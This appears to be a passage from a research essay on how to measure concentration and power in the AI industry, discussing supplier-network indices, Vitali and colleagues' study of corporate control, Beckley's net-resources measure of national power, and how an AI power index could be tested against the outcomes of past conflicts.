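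The index counts customers as well as suppliers. Its benchmark for perfect equality is 1 divided by the number of companies, which implies that each relationship counts once for the seller and once for the buyer. A monopolist with 100 customers would therefore have only half the total, and the index would be about 0.25 instead of 1. So an effective number of 18.4 doesn't mean that a chip buyer can choose from 18 comparable suppliers.

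Press coverage can push the numbers the other way, because a company that journalists write about constantly will look more central than its business alone would make it. The map merges duplicate reports within a month but counts the relationship again the next month. Microsoft's investment relationship with OpenAI appears in all 48 months, so it counts at least 48 times, while a bigger contract that made the news once counts once and a secret contract doesn't count at all.

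The evidence on whether concentration is rising is mixed. Cen and colleagues conclude that it is, and the top 10%'s share has risen since the end of 2023. But the effective number of companies has also risen, which means the HHI has fallen. Both can happen if many small firms join the network while relationships at the top spread across more large firms.

Which company comes first depends on the measure. Google has the most relationships. OpenAI leads on PageRank, which gives more weight to links from well-connected organisations. Nvidia reaches the most organisations within two steps down the chain. A fourth measure ranks organisations by how far upstream they are as suppliers. TSMC is at the top and the US government is at the bottom, because governments mostly buy AI products. That ranking leaves out regulatory power, such as the US government's power to decide whether Nvidia may sell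 its best chips to China.

### Who controls the owners

In an older map, *The network of global corporate control*, Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011) tried to measure control directly. They used 2007 data to trace the shareholders and subsidiaries of 43,060 transnational corporations through about a million ownership links. There is no single obvious way to translate shares into control, so they tried three rules. The table applies each rule to a company with one 60% shareholder and two 20% shareholders.

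| Rule | Control of the 60% holder | Control of each 20% holder |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold: a majority owner has full control | 100% | 0% |
| Linear: control equals the shareholding | 60% | 20% |
| Relative: the holding squared, divided by the sum of all squared holdings | 82% | 9% |

Control then passes up the chain. If A owns 60% of B and B owns 60% of C, the threshold rule gives A control of all C's revenue, though A has a claim on only 36% of C's profits. When companies own parts of one another, the calculation can count the same control many times. In a test network of six firms worth 6 in total, the standard formula gave one firm control over a value of 54, and a corrected method reduced this to 3.7.

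Under the threshold rule, 737 shareholders held 80% of the control over the corporations' revenue. A core of 147 companies, mostly financial firms that owned large parts of one another, held nearly 40%. Under the other two rules, it took 763 and 648 shareholders to reach 80%. These similar results are reassuring about the arithmetic, but they don't test the assumption behind all three rules that whoever holds the shares uses them to steer the company.

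Fund managers are the main problem for that assumption. Capital Group, Fidelity's parent FMR, State Street and Vanguard, all in the top eight, invest largely on behalf of clients. A manager may vote the shares, but the clients receive the gains and can take their money elsewhere, and many funds have no plan for the companies they own. Vitali and colleagues reply that large investors can influence managers in private conversations, using their votes as leverage. The voting records they cite are mixed. A Fidelity fund sided against management on governance proposals 33% of the time, while 11 other funds did so more than 60% of the time on average.

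Vitali and colleagues also point out that only 49 of the 737 were mutual funds. But they identified those 49 by a single industry code, and all four managers just named appear in their ranking under other codes. The objection therefore applies to far more of the measured control than the share held by those 49. The safest reading is that the top shareholders were in a position to exert control. Vitali and colleagues acknowledge that no study had shown the core acting as a bloc.

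The ranking was also a poor guide to who would last. Within about a year of the end of 2007, Lehman Brothers, ranked 34th, had gone bankrupt, and Merrill Lynch, ranked 10th, had agreed to sell itself to Bank of America, ranked 25th.

The same rules would produce odd results for Anthropic. The linear rule would assign Amazon and Google 28% of the control if applied to shares, though their stock has no general vote. Applying the threshold rule to votes would give the founders all of the control and the Long-Term Benefit Trust none, even though the trust elects most of the board.

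### Checking a power index against wars

Researchers can test measures of national power against the recorded outcomes of past wars and disputes. The standard measure, the Composite Index of National Capability, averages a country's shares of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, military personnel and military spending, all with equal weight.

Beckley (2018), in *The Power of Nations*, argued that gross totals of this kind mislead because they ignore liabilities. A large population produces a great deal, but it also has to be fed, policed and defended. What matters in a contest is what remains. As a rough stand-in for these net resources, Beckley multiplied GDP by GDP per person:

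net resources ≈ GDP × (GDP ÷ population)

In this formula, a country with a GDP of 100 and a population of 100 scores 100, while one with a GDP of 60 and a population of 10 scores 360 despite its smaller economy. At a given GDP, a larger population therefore lowers a country's score, whereas in the capability index it raises the score. Past conflicts provide evidence on which treatment of population is right, so the choice doesn't have to rest on expert opinion alone.

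Beckley compared how often the side that scored higher on each measure won disputes and wars over roughly two centuries. The net measure predicted winners more accurately than GDP alone or the capability index. It also helped explain cases such as Britain's defeats of China in the 19th century, when China had far more people and a larger economy.

Scholars usually apply the capability index to a dispute by dividing one side's score by the two sides' total. Kenkel and Carroll report in *Replication Data for: Prediction, Proxies, and Power* that this ratio is "barely better than random guessing" at predicting how military disputes end. They used machine learning to build a better measure from past disputes. Scholars had relied on the older ratio for decades, so a composite index can become standard without predicting much.

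These tests miss many of the easy wins that great power brings, because a country that expects to lose will often give way before anyone records a dispute. The data therefore overrepresent close contests. Bachrach and Baratz's objection to studying only open decisions also applies to wars.

### Outcomes for an AI index to predict

Researchers could test an index of power in AI in the same way. They would need a list of conflicts between two actors, and scores they had fixed beforehand.

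| Conflict | What to record in advance | What counts as winning |
|---|---|---|
| Contested law | Each side's published position on the bill | The final text is closer to that side's position |
| Refused contract | The terms each side insists on | The other side accepts them within a set time |
| Blocked deployment | The developer's announced plan and the objector's demands | The plan goes ahead unchanged, or the objector stops or alters it |

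Cen and colleagues' data could supply some cases, because the data label regulation and disputes as well as sales. The cases include a Munich court's finding that OpenAI infringed copyright, and xAI's agreement with Mississippi's environmental regulator to remove its temporary turbines by July 2027. An index based on resources would have ranked xAI above the regulator. But xAI may have planned to remove the turbines anyway, so a researcher would also need to know its earlier plans.

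Who won a conflict can also depend on how it is defined. In the dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use, Anthropic won if the conflict was over who set Anthropic's contract terms, but the Department of War won if it was over who decides which AI the department buys. A researcher who defined the conflict after seeing the result could make almost any index look accurate.

Kim and colleagues' index is at particular risk here because experts score the degree of power one actor has over another. Experts who know that Anthropic kept its terms will probably give the department a lower degree of power over it, so the index will "predict" an outcome they already knew. Only conflicts that began after the scoring would be a fair test of the index.

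The test would need many cases. An index that picked the winner in 13 of 20 conflicts would be right 65% of the time, but coin tosses would do at least as well about 13% of the time. With 65 right out of 100, that probability falls to about 0.2%. The index should also beat simple rules. If governments won 14 of the 20 conflicts, always picking the government would be more accurate than the index and would require no data on compute, money or votes.
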